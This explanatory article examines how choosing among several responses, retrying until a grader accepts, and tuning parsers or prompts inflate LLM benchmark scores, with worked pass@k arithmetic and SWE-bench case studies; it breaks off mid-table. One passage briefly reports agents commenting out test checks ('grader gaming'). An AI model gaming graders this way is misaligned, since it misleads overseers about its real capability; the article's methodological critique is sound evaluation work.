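# Response selection and the integrity of LLM benchmark scores

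## What does a benchmark score measure, and where do choices enter it?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, and a procedure for grading the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, usually receives a single score, such as the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and other people use them to choose between models.

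*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the benchmark format to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA needed a way to tell whether the AI work it funded was making progress. Researchers built their systems using public data, and DARPA had the systems tested on data the builders had not seen.

To score an LLM, evaluators must also decide how to extract an answer from a few paragraphs of text, which answer counts when the model gives several, and which run to report. If they make these choices after seeing which option scores best on the test, they will tend to report a higher score than the model would get on new questions.

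### Two items, from prompt to grade

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, with the reference needed to grade it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. Its *Tutorial* includes an item from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical situations. The item begins with pet groomers demonstrating how to groom a pet and offers four possible endings. In ending B, a person starts combing out hair with a brush, and in ending C, a person shows how electric shears trim a dog's coat. The *Tutorial* gives C as the *gold answer*, the reference that decides whether a response is correct.

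The software turns the item into a prompt containing the opening, the four lettered endings and an instruction about format. In UK AISI's *ARC*, the documentation for a similar test of grade-school science questions, the prompt requires the whole response to take the form "ANSWER: $LETTER", where $LETTER is a letter from A to D. The model then produces a *response*, which is everything it writes for the item in one attempt. Suppose it writes a sentence about grooming salons and ends with "ANSWER: C". An *extraction rule*, or parser, turns this response into the answer that the software will grade. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists a rule for such prompts that extracts the letter after "ANSWER:". The letter matches the gold answer, so the item gets a 1.

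If the model had written "the third ending" and stopped, the extraction rule would have found no letter. A response from which the rule can't extract a gradable answer is an *invalid response*. Inspect would count this one as incorrect and add 0 to the average, even though a human reader could see that the model had picked C.

A coding item goes through the same steps but takes longer. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, draws its items from bug reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a code change. One report was that Django, a web framework, accepted usernames ending in a line break. The human fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two text-matching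 patterns, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the end.

Here the response is the model's full record of reading files, running commands and editing code, and the extraction rule keeps only the final code change. Hidden tests serve as the gold answer. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, so they detect changes that break something else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

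How test results are combined into a score is also a choice. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in scientific software, reports both the average result across a task's private tests and a stricter score that gives credit only if all of them pass. A code change that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Finally, the software averages the grades. A model that solves 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, a version screened by human engineers, scores 80%. A separate problem is that the tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, are broken.

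### What the score estimates

Those 500 bugs have already been fixed, so the score matters as an indication of how the same model, in the same *configuration* (the prompt, sampling settings, tools and surrounding code it runs with), would do on fresh items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this in terms of error. The *empirical error*, which is the average error over the test items, estimates the *expected error*, which is the average over the whole population the items came from.

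The same thing in terms of correct answers takes three lines. Let θ be the chance that this model in this configuration solves a fresh item. Let g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ be the grades on n test items, each 0 or 1. Then

score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If the items are random draws from the population, each grade has expected value θ. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the score also has expected value θ. This makes the score an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated tests, although any one score may be above or below θ. For 400 correct out of 500, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is about 1.8 percentage points if the items are independent.

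The argument assumes that the model, prompt, parser and grading rule would have been the same whatever the grades turned out to be. Suppose instead that an evaluator tries prompts A and B and reports the higher score. The reported score is never below either prompt's score, so its expected value is at least the true accuracy of the better prompt, and is higher whenever the worse prompt has some chance of coming out ahead. If both prompts have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests them on 100 items with independent results, each score has a standard error of 5 points and the higher of the two averages about 53%.

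Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that if a function is fixed in advance, its average over a random sample is close to its true mean with high probability. That guarantee fails once the function is allowed to depend on the sample, and so do confidence intervals. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't run many versions. Dwork and colleagues cite what the statisticians Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths". If different data would have led an analyst to run a different analysis, that analysis must be counted too, even though nobody ran it. For example, an evaluator has this problem if they look for parser bugs because a score looks low but would have left the parser alone if the score had looked high.

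Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring expected performance from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. They add that the first condition can be weaker, since the inference still holds after some reuse of test data, but with wider error bounds. A score can therefore still be informative after someone has looked at the test results, but the usual error bars no longer apply, and the possible error has to be worked out separately.

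Training on test items breaks the first condition by changing the model. For example, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could recite the Django username fix when given only the item's ID. Agents that tamper with tests obtain false grades, for instance by commenting out the checks, which Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* classes as "grader gaming". Selection, by contrast, can inflate a score even when the model has never seen the items and every grade is right.

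The phrase "how the model would do" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on these particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators may not make clear which they mean. The distinction matters when evaluators choose which result to report. If an evaluator runs one configuration five times and reports the best run, the advantage is luck, and a sixth run on the same questions will probably score lower. A prompt that happens to suit these particular questions is harder to catch, because it really does raise benchmark accuracy and its advantage remains when the same questions are rerun. That advantage will shrink or vanish on new questions.

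### The score as a chain of stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the score S of a model m as a composition of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of items and gold answers. P, the prompt specification, turns each item into the text the model receives, including any format requirements. I is inference, which runs the model with its randomness settings, length limit and any stop strings. E is extraction and scoring, which obtains an answer from each response, grades it, and determines whether an invalid response counts as wrong or is excluded from the total. A is aggregation, which combines the grades into one figure.

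On this description, the score measures the whole chain, so a change in any function can move it even if the model stays the same. An unbiased score may therefore still understate what the model knows. If a strict parser discards a third of the correct answers, the score will be low, but it will still be a good estimate of how the model and that parser perform together, because the parser will discard about a third of the correct answers on new items too.

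Berriche and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a change in the chain. Changing the prompt or the inference settings requires generating new responses, whereas changing the parser only requires re-scoring stored ones. Re-scoring isolates the parser's effect exactly because everything else stays fixed. That makes it useful for research, but it is also where selection is easiest, because an evaluator with the stored responses and gold answers can try twenty parsers without calling the model again.

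### Where selection enters

A *selector* is anything that picks one response or configuration from several candidates. It may be a program, another model or a person. It can choose among responses to one item, among ways of reading or repairing a response, or among configurations, runs and models.

**Responses to one item.** LLMs usually generate text with some randomness, so an evaluator may collect several different responses to the same prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the way these responses are combined affects what the score measures. A majority vote needs only the responses, but pass@k credits an item if at least one of k responses is correct, so it also requires the *held-out outcome*, the result of grading a response against the gold answer or hidden tests.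 Choosing a response by that result is called *oracle selection*. A mild version appears in UK AISI's tutorial, where an agent searching for a hidden string in a hacking exercise may try again if its first submission is wrong. That may be reasonable for a contest in which the organisers tell players at once whether they have found the string, but most questions people ask a model come with no such signal.

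**Readings and repairs.** A *repair* is any change to a response, or to how it is read, that makes an invalid response gradable. Accepting "the third ending" as C is a sensible repair, but it becomes harmful if the evaluator knows that C is correct and would have been less generous to "the second ending". Software can do the same thing without anyone intending it. One of Inspect's scorers extracts answers with a text pattern, and if the pattern captures several values, the default setting gives credit when any of them matches the gold answer. With a pattern that captures two letters, a response naming B and then C would pass whether the gold answer was B or C.

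A rule like that can be set long before the run, so the average is an unbiased estimate of how often the right answer appears among the candidates. But a user who lacks the gold answer can't pick it out, and the resulting inflation would be about the same on a test ten times as long. By contrast, the gain from reporting the better of two equally good prompts shrinks as the test grows, because it comes from chance differences between their scores.

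Trying several prompts is common and often necessary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science observes that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do. It advises tuning prompts on items separate from those in the reported result, and calls the failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do). *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) notes that teams can run many configurations and report only the best, which is rational under current rules and inflates apparent progress.

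Whether a selection is acceptable depends on the information the selector had when it chose. A choice made without access to held-out outcomes is *outcome-blind*. Majority voting is outcome-blind, and so is an agent's choice between two code changes if it runs only the tests visible in its workspace and has no access to the hidden ones. Tuning a prompt on separate items is also outcome-blind, because the grades that guide it come from other questions. Keeping whichever parser gives the higher total is not outcome-blind, even if the evaluator never opens the file of gold answers, because the total is computed from held-out outcomes.

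The date of a choice is at best a rough guide to whether it was made blind to outcomes. Someone who fixes a parser a week after the run is still making an outcome-blind choice if they see only the responses, not the gold answers or grades. A parser chosen the day before the run is not an outcome-blind choice if the person choosing it has seen last month's scores for the same model on the same items.

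## How much does counting the best of several responses raise a score?

If a model answers a question correctly three times in ten, an evaluator who asks once will usually record a failure. An evaluator who asks eight times and gives credit for any correct response will record a success 94% of the time, although the model is the same. The gain depends only on the number of responses and the chance that each is correct, so an evaluator can calculate it in advance.

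### The formula for one item

Let p be the chance that a single response to an item is correct. This is the item's *pass@1*, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If the responses are independent, each fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Independence means that the model produces each response without seeing the others. Extra attempts don't raise the score of a model that writes the same text every time.

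The measure became standard after Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. They wrote 164 short programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. On a single attempt, Codex had a 90% chance of passing the tests for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The chance was 17% for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions and 0.5% for one that unscrambles a string. In 100 attempts, Codex would almost certainly pass the first two at least once, and it would have a 39% chance of passing the third at least once.

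Codex-S, a version with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one response each. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 responses per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed, it solved 77.5%. They describe pass@k as picking the best response "by an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". When they instead picked the response to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), which requires no access to the tests, Codex-S solved 44.5%. This method raised the score by about 7 points, compared with about 40 for the oracle.

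### Estimating it from a limited number of responses

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from the responses they have. The simplest method is to generate k responses and check whether any is correct, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each item and is therefore noisy. Chen and colleagues generate n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

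estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five responses, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The estimate is unbiased because the five responses in any group are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. The formula averages over all the groups, which doesn't change the expected value.

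Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives too low a figure on average. Here the observed rate is 3/10, so the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. This is correct if the true p is 0.3, but even then, ten responses won't always contain exactly three successes. Averaged over all the possible counts for that p, the formula gives 0.760, while the unbiased estimator gives the true value of 0.832. The unbiased estimator is too high when c is 3, but its errors cancel over repeated tests.

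The formula can also give a meaningless figure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents, criticises evaluations that treat the test cases for one program as separate attempts. If one program passes three of its ten tests, entering n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5 would again give 0.917, but the program is wrong and there was no second attempt.

### From one item to a benchmark

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its items' pass@k values (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026). On a 100-item test, for example, a model might have a 0.9 chance of solving each of 50 easy items in a single attempt, a 0.3 chance for each of 30 medium items and a 0.02 chance for each of 20 hard ones. The table gives the expected number of items counted as solved.

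| Items | p | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 medium | 0.3 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| 20 hard | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Score (%) | | 54.4 | 65.6 | 81.3 | 92.7 |

The score rises by about 27 points between one response and eight. Medium items account for 19 of those points, because easy items have little room to improve and hard items need far more than eight attempts. The formula has to be applied to each item separately, because applying it to the average success rate of 0.544 would give 99.8% at k = 8, which is too high.

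Counting the best of several responses can also change which of two models ranks higher. A model that always solves the same 60 items and never solves the other 40 scores 60% for every k. It scores higher than the model in the table when each gives one response, but lower when each gives two or more. The 60% model is better for someone who will read one answer and act on it.

Sampling settings complicate comparisons further. Raising the temperature makes responses more random, so repeated attempts vary more. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Lambert points out in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training language models, that a reported pass@1 depends on these settings as well as on the model. If a developer publishes both figures at their best temperatures,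 there may be no single configuration that achieves both.

There are still good reasons to measure pass@k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses it with eight responses per question to check whether training has widened the range of problems a model can ever solve. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that pass@k matches ordinary use, because people prompt a model several times and look through the responses for one that works. This fits someone who can check an answer easily, for example by running a short program, but fits poorly when someone asks a medical question because they don't know the answer. For that person, eight responses of which one is correct may be worse than a single response with a known error rate.

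### What a guesser would score

On a multiple-choice test, some of the rise in pass@k requires no knowledge at all. A program that picks one of four options at random has p = 0.25, and its pass@8 is

1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing alone would score about 90% at k = 8. On yes-or-no questions, it would score 99.6%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it would score only 0.8%, which is one reason pass@k is more informative for mathematics problems with open answers than for multiple-choice questions. Even on open-answer problems, a model that has narrowed the possibilities to a handful can do well by guessing among them.

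*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck, and recommends values between 2 and 32. But no fixed cap suits every test, because a random guesser on four-option questions scores 99.99% at k = 32. Pass@k results for questions with few possible answers should therefore include the guesser's score at the same k.

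### When the grader accepts wrong answers

So far, every grade has been assumed correct, but real graders make mistakes, and repeated attempts give the model more chances to benefit from them. Suppose a model can never solve a certain coding item, but 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests. After 50 attempts, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one wrong program has passed and the item counts as solved.

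Responses to the hard items in the table also pass 2% of the time. The grades alone don't show whether those passes are correct programs or wrong ones that the tests failed to catch. If all the passes on those 20 items were false, they would add 0.4 points to pass@1 and 12.7 points to pass@50, so a grader that is accurate enough for single responses may not be accurate enough for the best of 50.

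More attempts don't make an accepted answer more trustworthy either. Let t be the chance that a response is right and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. If someone keeps generating responses until one passes, the chance that the accepted response is right is

t / (t + f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. If t and f are both 0.02, half of the accepted programs are wrong, whether the first pass comes on attempt 3 or 300. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) therefore argue that false passes cap the accuracy resampling can reach, however much computing power is used. They found that models with lower single-response accuracy had higher rates of false passes on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. When they counted the harm done by accepting wrong code, the best number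 of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false passes on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions with many more tests, and on the programming-contest problems in CodeContests.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often wrong code passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The programmers who fixed the original bugs wrote those tests to confirm their own fixes, so the tests may miss errors in other fixes.

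One benchmark task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The password must be a string, and the human-written fix converts it to a string. The original test uses only a password that is already a string, so 25 patches from AI agents passed without converting it. They failed a new test that used other kinds of input.

Yu and colleagues built their stronger tests in two stages, mostly with GPT-5. In the first stage, the model wrote new tests from the bug report, the human fix and the existing tests, then loosened any that required the human fix's exact details. A separate program traced which lines of code affect, or depend on, the lines the human fix changed. The model then wrote tests for any of these lines that no test had yet run. In the second stage, the model deliberately wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests. A majority vote of three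 LLM judgements decided whether each patch behaved differently from the human fix. The model then wrote tests to catch the wrong patches still passing.

The researchers applied the stronger tests to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 items. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points across the 30 agents. Each agent had submitted only one patch per item, so the false passes inflated scores without any retries on the hidden tests.

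Stronger tests can also reject correct code. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 items by hand and found 53 where their new tests required details of the human fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. If the tests for those 53 items are not strengthened at all, the number of rejected patches drops to 1,683, about 15% of the total, and the average fall drops to 11.2 points.

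Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. A patch that fails only on a non-string password, for example, may be incomplete rather than wrong. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. The exact percentage depends on how strict the reviewer is, but the logic errors alone indicate a substantial problem.

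Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 items from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score much lower, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

Outside programming, a final answer can match the gold answer for the wrong reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on decisions governed by written rules, such as whether to accept a claim. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline even though a valid waiver applies, while the other notices the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Across six models, between 24.8% and 76.7% of the correct responses gave incomplete grounds. Many of these may still be sound decisions, because complete grounds must include every relevant condition, even when one would settle the case. But when the only options are to accept or reject, repeated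 attempts will soon produce the right answer regardless of the reasoning.

### Retrying until the grader accepts

An evaluation can use oracle selection without labeling its score pass@k. Suppose the software grades each response, tries again after a failure, and stops after a success or eight attempts. It saves only the last response for each item. On the 100-item test above, the saved file will contain 100 responses, about 81 of them correct. It will look like an ordinary single-response run with a score of 81%, although the model's pass@1 is 54.4%. The model will have produced only about three responses per item on average, so the computing bill may not look suspicious either.

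An evaluator who reruns only the failed items, perhaps suspecting a network fault, raises the score in the same way but by less. One rerun turns pass@1 into pass@2, which adds 11 points in the example. A real network fault is a good reason to rerun an item, but the evaluator needs to identify the fault from the error log and apply the same rule to items that passed.

In both cases, the held-out outcome determines when the model stops. Without that outcome, a user would receive the first response, which is still correct with probability p.

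### Self-correction that stops at the gold answer

This problem came up in research on self-correction in 2023. Typically, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Some studies checked each answer against the reference answer and stopped the loop once the two matched. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) repeated the procedure with and without that check, allowing up to two rounds of correction on GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

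| Model and test | First answer | Stopping at the gold answer | Two rounds without the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When the software checks responses against the gold answer, the score can't fall below that of the first answers, because the model never gets to revise a correct one. Without that check, every score fell. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 often abandoned a correct choice when prompted to look for problems, because the wrong options there also tend to seem relevant. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct, which they hadn't needed to do when the software used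 the gold answer.

CommonSenseQA questions have five options. After a wrong first answer, a guesser who knew only that it was wrong could pick two of the remaining four at random and would include the right one half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The reported 89.7% is only 1.8 points higher, so nearly all of the apparent self-correction could have come from eliminating rejected options.

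These models are old, and their results don't settle whether current ones can correct themselves. They do show that a test of the claim has to let the model decide when to stop. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) follows this design. It prompts the model to critique its first answer and then to write a new one, with an instruction to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors.

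Researchers still use gold answers inside such loops, and sometimes this is reasonable. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) does so openly in a study of where models' reasoning fails, and acknowledges the objection that such labels may be unrealistic in many applications. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) audits methods for cutting a model's reasoning short. It tries several length limits on each question and has an "oracle" choose the shortest one that yields the correct answer, which gives a reference point for judging real stopping methods. The oracle's accuracy is still a best-of-several figure, because a question counts as solved if any of the limits yields the correct answer. It would be misleading only if someone presented it as the accuracy of a usable method.

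### Searching through many candidates

The risk grows when an automated search generates the candidates, since it can try hundreds. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model does better if it skips or repeats some of its layers, the processing steps that normally run in a fixed order. They call each alternative order a program. For part of the study, they turned puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, into four-option multiple-choice questions.

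On 262 training puzzles, the model solved 31% with its layers in the normal order and missed 181 puzzles. For 82 of the missed puzzles, a search over alternative programs found at least one that seemed to fix the answer. The researchers then rescored all the discovered programs with the four options in three new orders. Only 119 of the 333 programs the search had marked as valid still chose the right answer under all three orders, which reduced the number of repaired puzzles from 82 to 38. The search had appeared to raise the share of solved puzzles from 31% to 62%, but after the check the figure was 45%.

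Štefánik and colleagues call the original count "a multiple-comparisons trap". A random guesser picks the right option under three separate orders one time in 64, but among 150 independent guessers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. Programs built from the same layers aren't independent, so this figure doesn't apply directly to the search, but it illustrates why one success among many attempts is weak evidence. The check did separate real repairs from luck. Of the programs marked valid, 36% passed it, compared with 1.3% of those the search had rejected, which is close to the 1 in 64 expected from guessing.

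For other parts of the study, the researchers introduced what they call a transferable oracle, which runs every candidate a second, independent time and gives credit for a question only if the same candidate is correct in both draws. They applied it to OLMo-3 and SmolLM3, whose developers published versions saved at many points during training. The ordinary oracle chose among the standard order and ten programs. The second draw showed that luck had added 16 to 26 points to its score for versions from early, general training, and 4 to 10 points for versions after later training. On OLMo-3, the transferable oracle still scored 18 to 24 points above the standard order.

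Štefánik and colleagues describe this as a conservative floor, because a good program with some randomness has to succeed twice. That is true for a single program, but in a large pool some candidate can still be right twice by luck. A candidate with success chance p is correct in both draws with probability p², so with k equally good candidates the chance that at least one earns credit is 1 − (1 − p²)ᵏ. For eight random guessers on a four-option question, this is 40%, compared with 90% from one draw each and 25% for a single guesser with one draw. A stricter method uses the first draw to choose a candidate and the second only to grade it, which would give the guessers 25%. Even this method gives an oracle's score on familiar questions, since choosing the candidate still requires the gold answer.

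### A Bayesian alternative

If the aim is to rank models by how often they are right, there are better uses for repeated responses than pass@k. The simplest is *avg@k*, the average grade over k responses to each item, which estimates pass@1. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian version called Bayes@N, where N is the number of responses per item. It starts from a prior, a description of which values of p are plausible before seeing any data, and updates it with the grades. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start, and c of N responses are correct, the estimate for the item is

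(c + 1) / (N + 2)

With three correct responses out of ten, Bayes@N gives an estimate of 0.333, compared with 0.3 for the plain average. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates across all items. For a fixed N, each extra correct response raises the score by the same amount, so Bayes@N always ranks models in the same order as avg@N. Its advantage is an exact formula for the uncertainty, which works even with few responses. For the single item above, the standard deviation is 0.13. Hariri and colleagues recommend treating two models as tied unless the gap between their scores is large compared with their combined uncertainty. The method can also handle partial credit, or a separate category for badly formatted answers.

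Hariri and colleagues write on the project page for *Don't Pass@k* that they ranked 11 models using eight responses per question, then saw the ranking change when they added a ninth. It changed again at 16. They eventually collected 80 responses per question on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On HMMT'25, the Bayes@N ranking settled after an average of about 44 responses per question, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k version. On BrUMO'25, the averages were about 27 and 49. On AIME'25, the ranking often failed to settle even with all 80 responses.

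This comparison treats the ranking given by the average over all 80 responses as correct, which somewhat favours Bayes@N. pass@8 estimates a different quantity and may rank models differently for good reason, as the example with the 60% model showed. The result still matters to anyone who uses pass@k as a general measure of which model is better, since they generate more responses and get a less stable ranking.

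Bayes@N reports uncertainty about a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions, not its accuracy on new ones. Consider a model that always solves 18 of 30 competition problems and always fails the other 12. Given enough responses, Bayes@N will estimate its score as very close to 60%, with almost no uncertainty. If the 30 problems are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error for the model's accuracy on new problems is still about 9 points, and more responses to the same 30 won't reduce it.

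## When is choosing among several responses legitimate?

A program that generates eight responses and submits one of them is itself a system, and a benchmark can measure how often the submitted response is correct. The selector is a legitimate part of that system if it uses only information that would be available when someone asks a new question.

In symbols, the model produces responses y₁ to yₖ to an item x, and the selector s submits one of them:

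ŷ = s(x, y₁, …, yₖ)

The evaluator grades only ŷ, the response chosen by the selector s. Anyone could apply s to a new question in the same way, so the average grade is an unbiased estimate of how often the whole system would be right. An oracle selector also needs the grades of all the candidates, y₁ to yₖ, which nobody has for a new question.

For a coding benchmark, a quick check is whether the selector could work on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A selector that compared each patch with the human-written fix would fail this check even if it had no access to the grades. Besides the patches, the selector should get only the information the model gets. Epoch AI, a research group, describes this as what a maintainer of the project would see.

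The maintainers of SWE-bench accept entries that make several attempts and review them, calling such entries "totally valid solutions" to the problem of fixing bugs. They also keep a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, where every model runs in the same minimal agent program, because an elaborate system's score is a poor measure of the model inside it.

### What each selector sees

A majority vote compares only the final answers of k responses and submits the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 25% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and a single response would do better. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that on some problems voting keeps failing however many responses there are, even if an accurate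 scoring model weights the votes.

A trained verifier, or reward model, reads the question and one response, then scores the response. Developers usually train it on graded responses, which is legitimate if those responses are to items outside the test set. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, describe a leaderboard entry from Nebius AI, which trained "critic" models on its agent's attempts and used them to pick the most promising attempt. If a critic's training data included graded attempts at the test items, it could have memorized which patches passed.

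Reward models can also do worse when they have more responses to choose from. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a mistake that the reward model scores above any correct answer. The chance that at least one response contains the mistake is 4% among 4 responses and 98% among 400, and whenever one does, the reward model will pick a response with the mistake over any correct one. Di and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They propose discarding answers that appear rarely and choosing the highest-scoring of the rest.

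An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to rate one response or compare two. It has access to everything the evaluator puts in the prompt, so the prompt should be checked for reference answers and grading notes.

For code, the selector can run tests. It may not use the hidden tests, so many of the systems that Martinez and Franch studied write their own. Agentless, for example, generates several candidate tests from the bug report and chooses among them by running them on the original code. Selecting responses with self-written tests is legitimate, as is running any examples supplied with the task, but a model that has misread the bug report may repeat the mistake in its test. SpecRover, another of the systems studied, has a second agent review the test for this kind of error.

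### One pool of patches, several selectors

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. They saved all the patches before comparing selectors. Every selector chose from the same eight patches per item, so any difference between their scores came from the choice and not from luck in generating the patches. They used the hidden tests only to score the chosen patches and to calculate an oracle's score.

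Their main selector worked in two stages. In the first, a model read the bug report and one patch and judged whether the patch would fix the bug. It did this five times per patch, and the selector dropped patches with too few yes votes. In the second, a model compared the remaining patches in pairs. It had to state a suspected cause of the bug, list what each patch changed, and then choose one patch or declare a tie. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same patch won both times. The system submitted the patch with the most wins.

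| How the patch was chosen | Items solved (%) |
|---|---|
| At random from the eight | 68.4 |
| The patch most similar in wording to the others | 70.0 |
| Critic, then pairwise comparison | 76.4 |
| Oracle | 79.0 |

A separate single run solved 67.0%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure a selector by the share of the possible gain it captures:

(selected − single) / (oracle − single)

With the separate run as the baseline, this gives (76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0), or 78%. The average of the eight saved patches gives 75% and is a better baseline, because the selector and the oracle both chose from those patches.

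Scoring the oracle on the same pool also shows where the system's 118 failures came from. For 105 of them, none of the eight patches passed, so no selector could have helped. For the other 13, the system chose a failing patch over one that passed. It may have been right to reject some of those passing patches, since the hidden tests sometimes accept wrong code.

The hidden tests may have slightly influenced the selector. The researchers tried six thresholds for how many yes votes a patch needed, and the scores on these 500 items ranged from 75.8% to 76.4%. The headline figure matches the highest score. If they picked the threshold from this comparison, the choice wasn't outcome-blind, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only three items.

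Adding more votes didn't help much. With pairwise comparison alone, the score was 75.5% with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. Votes from the same model on the same two patches aren't independent, because a model that misjudges a patch once will probably misjudge it again. If the votes were independent, a judge that is right 60% of the time on each vote would be right about 85% of the time by a majority of 25 votes.

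### How far real selectors fall short

Sunkaraneni and colleagues repeated this with other models and tasks. For the coding agents in this table, the selector used only pairwise comparison. Each pool had eight responses per item, except those for LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, which had five.

| Model and task | Single (%) | Selected (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
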